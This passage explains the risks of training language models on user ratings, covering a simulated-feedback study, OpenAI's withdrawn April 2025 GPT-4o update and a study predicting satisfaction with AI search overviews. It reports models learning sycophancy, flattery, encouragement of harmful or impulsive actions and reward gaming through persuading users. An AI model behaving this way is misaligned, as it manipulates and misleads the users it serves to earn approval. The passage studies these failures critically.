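The experiments measured harm separately from the ratings. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were harmful, and in the advice setting the researchers also counted how often the simulated user took the harmful action. Both measures got worse as the ratings improved. But no real person rated an answer or followed the advice, and Williams and colleagues describe the feedback in the advice setting as unrealistic. Their search for longer-term manipulation was also inconclusive, because training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't produce noticeably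 more harm than training over one or two.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released the GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and soon withdrew it. According to OpenAI, the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

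OpenAI explained the sycophancy in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second post is more detailed and more cautious. The update had combined the new reward with other changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

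OpenAI says it believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the first part of this statement, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the rest.

Some made-up numbers illustrate this explanation. Suppose the primary reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, so training favours honesty. If users' ratings add 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one, the totals become 1.3 and 1.4. Training now favours flattery, because the 0.4 difference in ratings outweighs the 0.3 difference in the primary reward.

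The ratings were part of the training, and the model became more sycophantic. OpenAI suspects that the ratings caused the change, but testing this would require a comparison, such as training the same update without the new reward. Some reports left out this uncertainty. For example, the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* states as fact that the new reward weakened the influence of other rewards.

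The same article reports that offline evaluations, which test a model before the public uses it, didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI had asked human testers to look at tone and style but had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers still felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in A/B tests had responded well.

In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new model and the company compares their responses with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. The thumbs ratings are the same kind of signal as the new reward, so if training had taught the model to earn thumbs-ups through flattery, the flattery would look like an improvement in the test. People who enjoy flattery may also prefer flattering answers in side-by-side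 comparisons and use the model more.

None of these measures shows whether people were better off. The main evidence from outside the ratings was the testers' doubts and the complaints after release. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was changing how it collected and used feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users adjust the model's behaviour. Long-term satisfaction should capture some harms that appear after the rating, but it is still the user's judgement, and a user may stay satisfied with a wrong answer for a long time.

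### Predicting satisfaction with search summaries

Search engines and recommender systems can also ask people how satisfied they are. Only some people answer, so a company that wants a reward for every search or recommendation has to predict the missing ratings from what people do. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tried this with AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

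The researchers collected ratings from 1 to 5 in two ways. In a laboratory study, 31 people rated the overviews for 554 searches. On a commercial search engine, a pop-up questionnaire collected ratings for 6,589 searches by about 5,400 people. They also recorded how long people looked at the overview, which results they viewed or clicked, and whether they searched again with different words.

These actions are hard to interpret. Someone who spends a minute reading a web page after seeing an overview may have found the overview inadequate, or it may have made them curious about a related subject. The researchers' method, STaRS, has a language model explain what each action suggests about the person's satisfaction and then predict the rating. For the commercial data, they trained a model with GRPO. Part of its reward was

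1 − |predicted rating − actual rating| / 4,

so predicting a 4 when the person had given a 2 earned 0.5. The rest depended on whether the model interpreted the most informative actions in the same way as a more capable model.

This use of ratings is safer than the ones above in that the model is rewarded for predicting ratings accurately, so persuading people to give higher ones would not increase its reward. It also has no way to persuade them, since it doesn't write the overviews.

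The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings on the commercial data, and the typical error was 1.08 points on the 5-point scale. The model did better than every method the researchers compared it with, but its predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. In the laboratory study, where there were too few ratings to train the model, the correlation was 0.41.

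Wang and colleagues also compared the ratings with automatic quality scores for each overview. On the commercial data, scores for whether an overview was faithful to its sources correlated with satisfaction at between 0.03 and 0.08. The correlations were higher for scores of relevance to the question, at between 0.23 and 0.32. One language model's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.29 on the commercial data but only 0.07 in the laboratory. The automatic scores also contain errors, which would weaken any real relationship. Even so, these results give little reason to think that a satisfied user has received an accurate summary. The researchers didn't measure whether people came away with the right answer.

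They suggest using predicted satisfaction as a direct reward for training the overviews. That would remove the safeguard, because the system that writes the overviews could then increase its reward by changing what people do. For example, if the predictor had learned that satisfied people stop searching, a confident but wrong overview could receive a high reward by convincing people they didn't need to check.
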